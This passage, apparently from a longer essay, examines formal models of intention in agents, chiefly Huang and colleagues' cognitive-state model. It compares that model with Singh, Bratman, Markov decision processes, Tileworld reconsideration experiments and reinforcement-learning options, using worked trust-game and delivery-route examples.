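Ten independent commitments require 1,024 combined intentions. Pairing each intention with a pure strategy makes this number much larger, because a pure strategy also determines the order in which someone does things. There are 9,864,101 ways to choose any number of ten errands and run them one after another. None of these describes someone who has decided to run all ten but hasn't chosen an order.

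*Intentions* suggests a way to reduce the difficulty. In Singh's account, an agent has exactly one strategy at any moment but intends every *necessary* consequence of carrying it out, so it can have any number of intentions at once. For example, a woman whose strategy is to go into town, post a letter and buy bread intends both to post the letter and to buy the bread.

The restriction to necessary consequences also keeps details the agent hasn't decided out of the intention. Singh gives the example of someone who intends to load paper into a photocopier. He has to pick up a particular ream and does so deliberately, but he didn't intend in advance to pick that one, since any other would have done. In a strict version of Huang and colleagues' model, the choice of ream has to be part of the strategy and therefore part of the intention.

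Singh's definition has the familiar problem of counting necessary side effects as intended, such as the day in hospital that an operation requires but the patient doesn't intend. It also doesn't reduce the number of strategies. A modeller can do that by including only the few combinations that matter for the question, or by letting one randomised strategy cover all the orders in which someone might run the errands. This is workable for a short interaction, but probably not for a person's whole working life. A model that stored each commitment separately, as Shoham's database does, would describe that person better.

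### Intentions that people fail to carry out

The most serious objection comes from psychology. People often don't do what they say they intend to do, whereas in this model an agent's intention controls its behaviour by definition.

Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran measured the gap in a 2006 meta-analysis, *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* They pooled 47 experiments in which a treatment strengthened participants' intentions compared with a control group, and checked whether behaviour also changed. The average effect was *d* = 0.66 on intentions but only *d* = 0.36 on behaviour. If results follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64% of it. Because these were experiments, they are better evidence that intentions affect behaviour than surveys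 that only show a correlation between the two.

More recently, in *The intention–behaviour gap in physical activity* (2023), Feil, Fritsch and Rhodes combined studies of people who intended to be physically active and found that nearly half did not follow through.

A defender of the model can reply that it describes the intention an agent has at the moment of acting, while the psychologists ask people about their intentions and observe their behaviour days or weeks later. In between, a person may change her mind, or something may stop her from doing what she intended. Singh gives an example of the second case, a cash machine that intends to pay out but has jammed rollers. The transition function can represent this failure without any change to the machine's strategy.

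In an invented example, a woman intends on Sunday to go running on Monday. There is a one in five chance of a storm. If there is no storm, there is a one in four chance that she changes her mind, and if she doesn't, there is a one in six chance that she forgets. The probability that she runs is 4/5 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 1/2, close to the rate in the studies. The storm and the change of mind are consistent with the assumption. Forgetting is harder to reconcile with it, because she still has the intention and doesn't act on it. The same is true of Bratman's absent-minded cyclist, who intends to stop at the bookstore but may well ride past it.

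The strict version rules out lapses such as forgetting to run, unless the modeller redescribes them. With a randomised strategy, the runner's intention could lead her to run only five times in six, but this makes forgetting look like part of her plan. The model could instead treat her action as an *attempt* to follow the plan, and let the transition function determine how often attempts fail. This seems better, because she still intends to run and the lapse is something that happens to her. However, the actions in the model are then no longer the ones that other people observe.

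A failure to act can be redescribed in so many ways that perhaps no behaviour could count against the model. If we conclude that the woman changed her mind whenever she doesn't run, then the claim that intentions determine behaviour is true by definition and predicts nothing. To test it, we would need evidence of her intention other than whether she runs, such as what she says she intends just before she is due to set out. Webb and Sheeran's experiments measure intentions separately, but too early to show whether people still had them when the time came to act.

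## How goals affect behaviour through the choice of intention

In Huang and colleagues' model, an agent's intention controls what it does, and its goals only help to select the intention. So if we already know an agent's intention and what has happened so far, learning its goals shouldn't change our prediction of its next action.

### The claim as a formula

A history in this model is a sequence of states, and each state includes everyone's goals. If "what has happened so far" means the whole history, anyone who knows it already knows the agent's present goals, so the claim that learning them adds nothing is trivially true. To get a claim that could be false, we have to leave out the attitudes. We call the remaining sequence of actions and outcomes the *history of play* and write it $h$.

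Let $G$ be the agent's current set of goals, $I$ an intention and $x$ an action. Since the agent has exactly one intention at a time, probability theory alone gives

$$P(x \mid G, h) = \sum_{I} P(I \mid G, h)\cdot P(x \mid I, G, h).$$

For each intention, we multiply the probability that the agent has it by the probability that an agent with that intention takes the action, and add the results. $G$ appears in both factors, so goals could affect behaviour by changing which intention the agent has and by changing what the agent does with that intention.

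In the model, each intention $I$ has a single action strategy $\sigma_I$. If this strategy doesn't depend on the agent's goals, $G$ disappears from the second factor:

$$P(x \mid G, h) = \sum_{I} P(I \mid G, h)\cdot \sigma_I(h)(x)$$

Huang and colleagues don't write out this formula, but it expresses their claim that goals affect behaviour only by helping to select an intention.

In this invented example, Alice is less predictable. If she has the active goal, she adopts the active intention with probability 0.8 and the passive intention otherwise. If she has the passive goal, she adopts the active intention with probability 0.1. As before, she invests with probability 0.9 under the active intention and 0.3 under the passive intention.

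| Alice's goal | Probability that she invests | If we know she has the active intention |
|---|---|---|
| active | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 | 0.9 |
| passive | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 | 0.9 |

Knowing Alice's goal helps a lot in predicting her next move, but only until we know her intention. In the formula, her goals affect only the weights in an average of 0.9 and 0.3, so the probability that she invests always lies between those two numbers. However much she wants to invest, she can't be certain to do so unless the modeller gives her another intention whose strategy is to invest with certainty.

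### Why determinism isn't enough

The deterministic behaviour assumption does not by itself imply that goals affect behaviour only through the choice of intention. In the 2017 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues explain the assumption with the intuition that "mental states determine temporal actions". An agent's mental state includes its goals, so the assumption allows goals to affect actions directly.

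Suppose Bob's only intention is to respond to Alice's investment, which he does by sharing if he is an investor and keeping if he is an opportunist. His cognitive state fixes his next action, as the assumption requires. But his intention is the same in both cases, so we can't predict what he will do without knowing his goal.

Pairing intentions with strategies is meant to exclude this version of Bob, who seems to have two strategies for one intention. The pairing doesn't require agents to act deterministically. Alice in the original trust game acts at random, but once we know her intention, also knowing her goal doesn't help us predict what she will do.

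| Agent | Does the cognitive state fix the action? | Does each intention have one strategy that ignores goals? | Do goals still help once we know the intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob with a single intention | yes | no | yes |
| Alice in the trust game | no | yes | no |
| Bob in the trust game | yes | yes | no |

However, the definitions don't stop a goal from affecting an action directly. An action strategy takes a history as its input, and when states include the agent's own goals, histories do too. "Share if I am currently an investor, and otherwise keep" could therefore count as one strategy. Bob's single intention would then have exactly one strategy, as the pairing requires, but his goal would still directly affect whether he shares or keeps. Ruling this out requires the extra assumption that strategies depend only on the history of play. All four strategies in the trust game satisfy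 this condition because they don't depend on the history at all, and the condition fits the way Huang and colleagues describe intentions.

### Guards on intentions

The formula doesn't give the probability that an agent with certain goals will adopt each intention. A modeller could list these probabilities for every history, but the list would be long after even a few rounds of the trust game. Huang and colleagues propose a shorter description based on *guards*, which are conditions on an agent's beliefs that must hold before the agent adopts a given intention or set of goals.

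Guards on intentions also depend on goals, so each combination of an intention and a goal set has its own guard. An investor and an opportunist can therefore have different conditions for sharing. Guards on goal sets work the same way but don't depend on the agent's other attitudes. Huang and colleagues base this design on the idea that changes in beliefs determine changes in goals and intentions, not the reverse. They also require each guard to concern the agent's own beliefs, which can include beliefs about what other agents believe. Otherwise, an agent might have to check a condition it has no information about.

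Each guard has a value between 0 and 1. If the guard is a yes-or-no condition, the value is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A guard can also be a degree of belief, such as the probability that Bob assigns to Alice being active, and its value is then that probability. Let $v_G(I, h)$ be the value of the guard on intention $I$ for an agent with goals $G$ after history $h$, and set it to 0 if the intention isn't legal. The probability that the agent adopts $I$ is its share of the total:

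$$P(I \mid G, h) = \frac{v_G(I, h)}{\sum_{J} v_G(J, h)}$$

If two legal intentions have guards with values 0.9 and 0.3, the agent adopts the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. If both values are 1, each intention has probability 1/2. If every value is 0, the formula divides by zero, so the modeller must ensure that at least one legal intention always has a positive value.

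Goals that other agents can't see affect behaviour only through the guards, because such goals can't change which intentions are legal. If the modeller sets every guard to "true", each legal intention is equally likely whatever the agent wants. In effect, a set of goals is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and gives a probability for each of its intentions.

### How Bob decides

Bob has four guards, one for each pair of a goal and an intention:

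| | Share | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Bob's belief that Alice is active is above 0.7 | Bob's belief that Alice is active is not above 0.7 |
| Opportunist | never | always |

For each goal, exactly one guard holds at any time, so Bob always adopts one of his intentions with certainty. If he is an opportunist, he keeps the money whatever he thinks of Alice. If he is an investor, his choice depends on how confident he is that she is active.

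In Huang and colleagues' example, Bob starts out thinking that Alice is active with probability 2/3. She then invests, which an active Alice does with probability 0.9 and a passive one with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule, his new belief is

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.3} = \frac{0.6}{0.7} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86.$$

This is above 0.7, so he adopts the intention to share and then shares. If his initial belief had been 1/3, the same calculation would give 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and he would keep the money. In general, an initial belief of $q$ becomes $3q/(1+2q)$ once she invests, which is above 0.7 exactly when $q$ is above 7/16, or about 0.44.

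| Initial belief that Alice is active | Belief after she invests | Investor | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.86 | shares | keeps |
| 7/16 | 0.7 | keeps | keeps |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | keeps | keeps |

Bob's initial belief of 2/3 was below the threshold of 0.7, so he would have chosen to keep if he had had to choose an intention before Alice moved. Her investment changes his choice for any initial belief above 7/16 and up to 0.7. Above 0.7, he would have been willing to share from the start.

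The paper makes some errors in its examples. One gives the initial probability that Alice is passive as 1/2 when it should be 1/3. Another swaps the two initial probabilities and leaves Bob's belief unchanged after Alice invests. Either of these last two errors alone would lead Bob to keep the money. With the swapped probabilities, his belief is 0.6 after a proper update, and with the correct probabilities but no update, it stays at 2/3. He shares only if he starts with the correct probabilities and updates his belief about Alice when she invests.

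We can also calculate how much Bob's goal matters before anyone has moved. From his point of view, the probability that Alice invests is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. If he is an investor, there is therefore a 70% chance that both players end with 20 dollars, and if he is an opportunist there is none. (Alice can't see his goal, so she arrives at a different estimate.)

Huang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.7 for illustration, and it doesn't follow from Bob being an investor. One could derive a threshold from the money at stake. Sharing costs Bob 20 dollars now. Suppose it would bring him future business worth $V$ dollars if Alice is active and nothing if she is passive. Then sharing pays on average if his belief that she is active is above $20/V$. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a $V$ of about 28.57 dollars. If $V$ were only 22 dollars, the threshold would be about 0.91, and Bob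 would keep the money even though he is an investor and is 86% sure that Alice is active. The label "investor" fits Bob in both cases, so the guard has to specify the threshold.

### The same goal over several rounds

Huang and colleagues think guards are most useful when Alice and Bob play repeatedly, because the same four conditions work in every round. Suppose they play six rounds with fresh money each time and, for simplicity, that Alice's attitudes never change and Bob knows this. The odds that she is active start at 2 to 1. They triple whenever she invests and fall to a seventh whenever she withholds, because a passive Alice is seven times as likely to withhold as an active one.

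| Round | Alice | Bob's belief that she is active | Investor | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invests | 0.86 | shares | keeps |
| 2 | withholds | 0.46 | no move | no move |
| 3 | withholds | 0.11 | no move | no move |
| 4 | invests | 0.27 | keeps | keeps |
| 5 | invests | 0.52 | keeps | keeps |
| 6 | invests | 0.77 | shares | keeps |

If Bob is an investor, he shares the money in round 1 and keeps it in round 4, although his goal is the same and Alice has just invested each time. One goal can therefore lead to opposite actions. Different goals can also lead to the same action, since an investor and an opportunist both keep the money in rounds 4 and 5.

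The table also shows why the claim about goals applies only to the *next* action. In round 4, Bob intends to keep the money whichever goal he has, so learning his goal doesn't help us predict that move. But it does help us predict his move in round 6, because only an investor will change his intention as his confidence in Alice recovers. Goals help us predict later actions even when we know an agent's present intention, because they affect how the agent revises it.

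In the original game, Alice's intention always matches her goal, so the sum in the formula has only one non-zero term. If her goal is the active one, she invests with probability 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.9. A model with a single label for both attitudes would therefore predict the same behaviour for her. Her case also cannot be used to test whether goals act only through intentions. That would require comparing agents with the same intention and different goals, like the investor and the opportunist who both intend to keep the money in round 4.

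### When a goal changes before the intention does

When an agent's goals change, it keeps its old intention until a second cognitive transition replaces it. If Bob decides to share while he is an investor and then becomes an opportunist, he will still share unless he also changes his intention.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be counter-intuitive. The modeller can avoid a delay in the outside world by putting the change of intention directly after the change of goals, but the definitions do not limit how long an agent can keep an intention that no longer suits its goals.

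Some delay between a change in goals and a change in behaviour is realistic. A man who has stopped caring about promotion may keep working late for weeks because he hasn't reconsidered his plans. Bratman attributed this kind of inertia to intentions. An unlimited delay is harder to justify for an agent that has noticed its goals have changed and has time to think.

The delay affects which statements are true under Huang and colleagues' operator for changes of goals. The formula $\mathbb{G}_{Alice}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would hold after every change of goals that Alice might make. Suppose she has the passive goal and the passive intention but might adopt the active goal, and let $\varphi$ be the statement that she will invest on her next move with probability at most 0.5. Then $\mathbb{G}_{Alice}\,\varphi$ is true, even though she would invest with probability 0.9 if she had the active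 intention. The operator changes only her goals, and with the passive intention she still invests with probability 0.3.

We need both operators to include the effect of Alice's new goal on her intention. $\mathbb{G}_{Alice}\,\mathbb{I}_{Alice}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would hold after any goal change she might make, followed by any change of intention she might then make. This formula is false, as we would expect. Everyone's attitudes also stay fixed in predictions further ahead, so a change of goals alone never changes the predicted probability of any future action.

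In another formal theory, the delay lasts one step. *A Theory of Intentions for Intelligent Agents* (Blount, Gelfond and Balduccini, 2015) describes agents that pursue *activities*, each a pair of a goal and a plan to achieve it. Selecting a goal, abandoning a goal, starting an activity and stopping one are all mental actions. *An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities* (Inclezan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the theory to answer questions about restaurant stories, and explains how such an agent behaves. The agent repeatedly interprets its observations, finds an intended action and attempts it. If it has achieved or abandoned the goal of its current activity, the intended action is to stop the activity, so it spends one step on stopping before it does anything else.

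A similar delay occurs at the start of an activity. In an example from Blount (2013), an agent, also called Bob, selects the goal of meeting John. He doesn't set off immediately, because he next intends to perform the mental action of starting an activity to achieve this goal.

In both theories, a change of goals affects behaviour only after a further mental change. The rules of Blount and colleagues' theory require the agent to make that change, whereas an agent in Huang and colleagues' model makes it only if its intention strategy leads it to. *Logic and Ethics*, which is about norms, also represents the connection between goals and behaviour, presenting a dynamic model in which accepting a norm about goals triggers a change in an agent's intentions and actions.

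### Goals that affect how well an agent acts

The claim that goals affect behaviour only through intentions is least plausible for activities that people can do well or badly. Suppose Maya and Tom both intend to study statistics from seven to ten every evening until their exam. Maya wants to understand the subject, and Tom wants his parents to stop worrying. Each evening, Maya concentrates for the full three hours with probability 0.95, and Tom with probability 0.8. If the evenings are independent, the chance of concentrating fully on ten evenings in a row is about 60% for Maya and 11% for Tom. They appear to have the same intention, but knowing their goals still helps us predict what they will do.

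Tom may also give up the plan sooner, for instance after failing a practice test. This is compatible with the model, since giving up changes his intention and the guards allow his goals to affect that change. The difference in concentration is a better counterexample, because it exists on evenings when both students still have their original intention.

If-then plans have larger effects on highly motivated people, which is some evidence that motivation matters in this way. It isn't decisive, because these people may be less likely to abandon their plans, a tendency the model can represent.

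A modeller could represent the difference between Maya and Tom in the transition function, so that both students attempt to concentrate but Tom's attempts fail more often. The formalism allows this because the transition function depends on the state, which includes goals. But this would give Maya and Tom different transitions, while Huang and colleagues describe the games for different combinations of attitudes as having the same ones. Tom's goal would also directly affect what happens when he tries to study, which contradicts the claim that goals matter only by helping to select an intention.

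A defender of the formula could say instead that Maya and Tom have different intentions. She intends to study carefully, and he intends to study enough to reassure his parents. Intentions are paired with strategies, and Maya and Tom concentrate with different probabilities, so their intentions differ. The formula is then correct again.

This reply is convincing if the students have decided to study in different ways. Maya may have decided to work through the exercises and Tom to reread his notes, and anyone who asked about their plans would learn this before watching them study. The reply is less convincing if both have made the same decision but Tom's mind wanders, since he never decided how often to lose concentration.

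The reply also makes intentions more numerous and less distinct from goals. With ten plans and four possible goal sets, an agent may need forty intentions instead of ten. If each goal set has its own version of every plan, anyone who knows the agent's intention can work out its goals. Learning the goals then adds nothing to a prediction, but only because the intention already contains them. Blount and colleagues openly accept something similar. In their theory, an activity is a pair of a goal and a plan, so the same plan used for two goals counts as two activities.

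A change of goals could help decide between the two accounts. Suppose Maya loses interest in statistics halfway through the term and now studies only to reassure her parents. If her goals affect her concentration directly, it should get worse immediately, even if she hasn't thought about her plans. If they work only through her intention, she should concentrate as well as before until she reconsiders her plans. We would need independent evidence of when she reconsidered. Otherwise, a defender of the second account could always say that she adopted a new intention when her mind began to wander.

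## Whether an agent needs intentions at all

Many models of agents leave intentions out altogether. If we fix what everyone else does, an agent faces a Markov decision process, and two things are then enough to work out its best behaviour. One is a *reward function* $R$, which gives the value of taking each action in each state. The other is the agent's beliefs about where each action leads, here the transition function $T$. Write $V(s)$ for the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible:

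$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The best actions in $s$ are those that achieve the maximum, and a *policy* that picks such an action in every state is optimal.

The reward function takes the place of goals, and no term in the equation represents the agent's earlier decisions. If Alice thinks Bob is 60% likely to share, investing pays her more on average than withholding, so she invests. Adding an intention to invest would not change the predicted action. Van Hees and Roy (2007) ask whether such a framework can account for agents who commit themselves by forming intentions. The answer depends largely on how much time and effort the agent needs to think.

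### When a reward function is enough

*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) compares an agent that follows an optimal policy with one that first adopts an intention, meaning a state it is committed to bringing about, and then plans how to reach it. Suppose the second agent always adopts the intention with the highest reward and makes the best plan for it. If the result of each action is certain, the optimal policy also recommends every action in that plan. The two agents then take the same route to the same state, provided they break ties in the same way.

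Simari and Parsons extend the result to actions with random results and to agents that can't fully observe the state. In these cases, reselecting the best plan at every step leads to optimal behaviour only if the agent allows for its own future changes of plan. Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 dollars or walk down a corridor that leads with equal probability to one of two rooms. One room has 8 dollars behind a red door, and the other has 8 dollars behind a blue door. The agent will see which room it is in when it arrives, so the optimal policy is to walk down the corridor and collect 8 dollars. But a fixed plan such as "corridor, then red door" is worth only 4 dollars on average. An agent that compares fixed plans therefore takes the 5 dollars, and being free to replan later doesn't help because it never enters the corridor.

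Intentions add nothing to the reward model if an agent can reselect the best plan at every step without using time or other resources. Such an agent follows the optimal policy, and its current plan has no influence on what it does next.

We can also translate in the other direction, by working out what a planning agent would intend in every possible state and recording the first action of each plan as a policy. Simari and Parsons point out that this would take at least as much computation as solving the decision problem directly, which can be an enormous amount. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each of which may or may not contain a target, there are 2<sup>400</sup> arrangements of targets, a number with 121 digits. A policy has to cover all of them, while a plan covers one path from where the agent is now. In earlier experiments, they found that the optimal policy did better on problems small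 enough to solve, but that planning agents could beat approximate policies on larger ones.

### When it pays to keep a plan

In this invented example, a delivery driver works from Monday to Friday. She earns 100 dollars a day on the best route and 40 on an outdated one. She starts Monday on the best route. Each night, there is a probability $q$ that roadworks make her current route outdated for the rest of the week. She is paid on Saturday, so she can't tell from her earnings whether this has happened. She can work out the best route again on any morning, but the time this takes costs her 15 dollars in earnings.

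If she works out the route every morning from Tuesday, she always has the best one and earns 500 − 4 × 15 = 440 dollars. If she keeps Monday's route all week, it is still the best one after $k$ nights with probability $(1-q)^k$, so she can expect to earn

$$500 - 60 \sum_{k=1}^{4} \big(1 - (1-q)^k\big).$$

She could also reconsider only on Wednesday.

| Chance per night that the route becomes outdated | Never reconsiders | Reconsiders on Wednesday | Reconsiders every day |
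|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **488** | 480 | 440 |
| 10% | 446 | **462** | 440 |
| 30% | 366 | 418 | **440** |

Keeping the route all week earns more than reconsidering daily if the chance of change each night is below about 11%. Reconsidering on Wednesday is the best of the three policies when that chance is between roughly 4.5% and 20%. If working out the route cost 30 dollars, the 11% threshold would rise to about 26%. If it cost nothing, reconsidering daily would earn her 500 dollars whatever the chance of change, and no other policy could earn more.

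The reward model can represent an agent like this driver, but only by including her intention in the state. We can add her stored route, and the number of days since she last checked it, to the state, and add "work out the route again" to her actions, at a price of 15 dollars. This larger problem is still a decision problem with a reward, and an ordinary optimal policy for it specifies when she should reconsider. But the state now contains a plan that she follows until she chooses to reconsider it, and she would act differently today if she had a different plan stored, so the plan is an intention in the sense of Huang and colleagues.

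Huang and colleagues can't use this argument to support their own model, because their agents can change their minds without penalty. They include intentions to describe how people with the same goals and beliefs may follow different strategies, and not always the best ones. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng et al., 2023) provides some experimental evidence that people spontaneously commit to a plan that keeps conflicting desires from affecting their actions. For example, some participants' choices showed a commitment to a distant future before they had reached a nearer one. This counts against a pure reward model as a description of people, but it doesn't show that they would do worse without commitment.

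### The Tileworld experiments

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a testbed for such questions in 1990. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, they describe a simulated robot that moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to earn points, while the world changes unpredictably and new holes appear. They propose that the best way for an agent to control its own reasoning depends largely on its environment.

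Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of this world to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered. A *cautious* agent reconsiders at every clock tick, a *bold* agent only when it has finished its current plan, and a third kind after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. But the advantage of caution also depends on how long planning takes.

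Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge showed this with similar experiments in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*. Their agent moved one square at a time on a 20-by-20 grid and scored by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared at random. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, on a scale from 1 to 80, and made planning take 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

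When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it had to plan again after every move. This fits the driver's case, where the longer thinking takes, the faster the world must change before constant reconsideration is worthwhile.

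The result when planning takes no time is more puzzling, because the cautious agent did worse than the bold one in slow worlds. An agent that replans optimally, without losing time, should never do worse than one that sticks to its plans. Schut and Wooldridge suggest that intuitively it is better to keep a plan when little is likely to change, but this explains only why reconsidering would be pointless, not why it would be harmful. A likelier explanation is that these agents plan suboptimally, because they always head for the nearest hole. Suppose an agent is on its way to two adjacent holes, five and six steps to the east, when a new one opens four steps to the west. A cautious agent turns round and fills one hole in the next twelve steps, whereas a bold agent fills two. Commitment can therefore help an agent that deliberates poorly, even when deliberation takes no time.

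### Reconsideration as a decision

The driver could choose her policy because she knew the rate of change in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that could adjust its own level of commitment as it went along. They adapted an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as one more action the agent can take. The agent has a default action, which is the next step of its current plan. Thinking is worth doing if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of the time it takes:

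$$\text{value of deliberating} = \text{expected improvement in the next action} - \text{cost of time}$$

The agent can't know the improvement before it deliberates, so it has to estimate it. In Schut and Wooldridge's version for the Tileworld, the agent divides its average distance to all the squares on the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps going if its target is nearer than the result, and otherwise reconsiders. For example, if the average distance is 10 and the target is 8 steps away, the agent keeps going if it expects one new hole but reconsiders if it expects two, since 10/2 is less than 8.

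This *adaptive* agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change when planning took no time. As planning took longer, it became only about as effective as the bold agent, although it made far fewer moves. It also became less committed, which is the reverse of what the driver should do. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning. But their Tileworld rule leaves out the time spent planning, although their general formula includes a penalty for time. The agent therefore takes account of the extra holes but not of the extra time it needs to respond to them, so the result may reflect this rule more than any general fact about commitment.

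Marc van Zee and Thomas Icard set up the problem more generally in *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning* (2015). Their agent acts in a Markov decision process that changes over time. At each point, it can either act on its current policy or think, which means computing a new optimal policy for the world as it now is. The agent has to learn when to do each, given how the world tends to change. The optimal policy, which was the alternative to intentions, is now what the agent is committed to, because it also goes out of date and takes effort to replace.

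Deciding whether to think also takes thought. If the driver spends ten minutes each morning calculating whether to recalculate her route, she should ask whether those ten minutes are worthwhile, then whether asking that is worthwhile, and so on. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) acknowledges this infinite regress and turns to fast approximate methods. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* treats it as a general problem for theories of rational choice by limited agents. In practice, the agent eventually has to follow a rule without evaluating it, such as checking the route on Wednesdays.

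Cariani argues that Schut and Wooldridge's agent really compares two rough quantities that it can easily observe, and that calling this a comparison of expected values adds little. He also doubts that these are the right quantities, since the value of a hole and its distance from the agent should matter too. Pollack and Ringuette's robot used an even simpler test, reconsidering when a new hole was worth at least a set number of points more than its current target. Cariani generalises this test to say that an agent should reconsider when some incompatible option is valuable enough in a respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. For example, a concert-goer might rethink a trip when she hears the name of the band, before considering the price or the journey.

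Any such test will sometimes be wrong. A test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. The test is also useful only if it takes less computation than deliberation. Planning researchers are still working on this topic. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes criticise most existing methods for controlling only how long an agent thinks before it starts to act.

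### Options that run until they end

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, has its own two-layer model, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999 in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*. They define an *option* as a policy together with a set of states in which the agent can start it and a rule that gives the probability of it ending in each state. A top-level policy selects an option, the option's own policy chooses every action until the option ends, and the top-level policy then selects another. For instance, an option might take a robot from anywhere in a room to a particular doorway, so that the robot can plan a route through a building in terms of doorways instead of single steps.

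Most parts of this model have a close counterpart in Huang and colleagues' model:

| Options | Cognitive states |
|---|---|
| states in which an option can start | legal intentions |
| top-level policy | intention strategy |
| the option's own policy | action strategy |
| rule for when the option ends | none (an intention lasts until the agent adopts another) |
| reward function | none (goals are labels without a numerical value) |

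An option is most like an intention while it is running. If we know which option it is and what has happened since it started, learning the reward function doesn't help us predict the next action. If the reward changes when the robot is halfway across the room, the robot still walks to the same doorway, just as Bob still shares if he becomes an opportunist after deciding to share.

However, options differ from intentions in how they represent commitment. An option includes its rule for stopping, so a stubborn robot and a fickle one walking to the same doorway are following different options. In Huang and colleagues' model, the two robots can have the same intention and differ in how readily they replace it. That model fits better with the view, common among logicians, that rules of commitment don't belong in the definition of an intention.

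Sutton and colleagues also consider a robot that can interrupt an option. They prove that if it switches whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again, it does at least as well as it would by finishing every option. This is the same result as for free replanning, and it has the same limits, since it assumes that the robot knows the relevant values and can compare them without using time or computation.

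Options are also a poor match for Bratman's future-directed intentions. An option starts to control behaviour as soon as the agent selects it, so the robot can't choose on Sunday to go to the doorway on Monday and do something else in the meantime. We could write one large option that covers both days, but Huang and colleagues need the same device for an agent with several commitments. Neither model represents a partial plan that leads the agent to look for means and rule out conflicting courses of action. Options are much closer to intentions as Huang and colleagues define them than to intentions as Bratman describes them.

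### Whether an intention is a reason to act

Thinking takes time and effort, which gives the driver a reason not to reconsider her route. Many philosophers deny that her intention also gives her a reason to *take* that route, because if it did, people could create reasons simply by making decisions. If a man decides on a whim to walk home across a frozen lake, his decision doesn't make the walk safer or more sensible.

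*On the Normativity of Intentions* discusses one view that accepts this conclusion. On this view, someone who fails to do what he intended is to blame only if the balance of reasons favoured doing it anyway, and his intention adds nothing. Another approach explains how intentions could matter by reducing them to desires. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, takes Robert Audi's theory as an example. On that theory, someone who comes to intend to mow a lawn comes to want this more than anything else, and a desire that strong is usually a good reason to act. But Mintoff doubts that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs. The theory also seems to give the man on the ice a reason for his walk.

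Bratman replies that an intention can affect what it is rational to do without counting as a reason for the intended action. Intentions influence which options an agent considers, not how much weight each option gets. In the cases Bratman emphasises in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the agent carries on out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider. This is rational if the habit is reasonable for her to have, which depends on its consequences in general. The driver who reconsiders her route only on Wednesdays is therefore rational to follow it on Tuesday, even if it became outdated overnight.

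Bratman restricts this defence to cases where the agent does not reconsider her plan, because of an objection J. J. C. Smart made to some moral theories. Smart thought it irrational to follow a generally useful rule when one can see that breaking it would be better, and called this rule-worship. The restriction avoids this problem because once the driver has compared the routes and found a better one, the value of her habit gives her no reason to stay with the old one.

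This seems a good answer to the objection, at least for agents for whom thinking takes effort. It also helps to choose between two ways of adding persistence to a reward model. One is to give the driver a bonus of, say, 20 dollars a day for staying on the route she intends to take. She would then keep an 85-dollar route even after working out that another would earn her 100, so her past decision would count as a reason. The other is to charge her 15 dollars for deliberating. She would still keep her route most of the time, but once she had paid the charge and knew that another route was better, she would switch, because the charge is the same whichever route she takes.

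Some real disadvantages of changing plans do work like the bonus. If the driver has told her customers when to expect her, changing her route may annoy them, and that is a reason to keep it. But this reason comes from what she told them, and she would have it even if she had announced the route by mistake and never intended to take it.

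## What observers can infer about goals and intentions

If goals affect behaviour only by helping to select an intention, an observer has to work backwards through the same two steps. An action is evidence about the agent's intention. It is evidence about the agent's goals only to the extent that different goals lead to different intentions. With $G$ for a set of goals, $I$ for an intention, $h$ for the history of play and $x$ for the observed action, Bayes' rule gives

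$$P(G \mid x, h) = \frac{P(G \mid h)\,\sum_I P(I \mid G, h)\,\sigma_I(h)(x)}{\sum_{G'} P(G' \mid h)\,\sum_I P(I \mid G', h)\,\sigma_I(h)(x)}.$$

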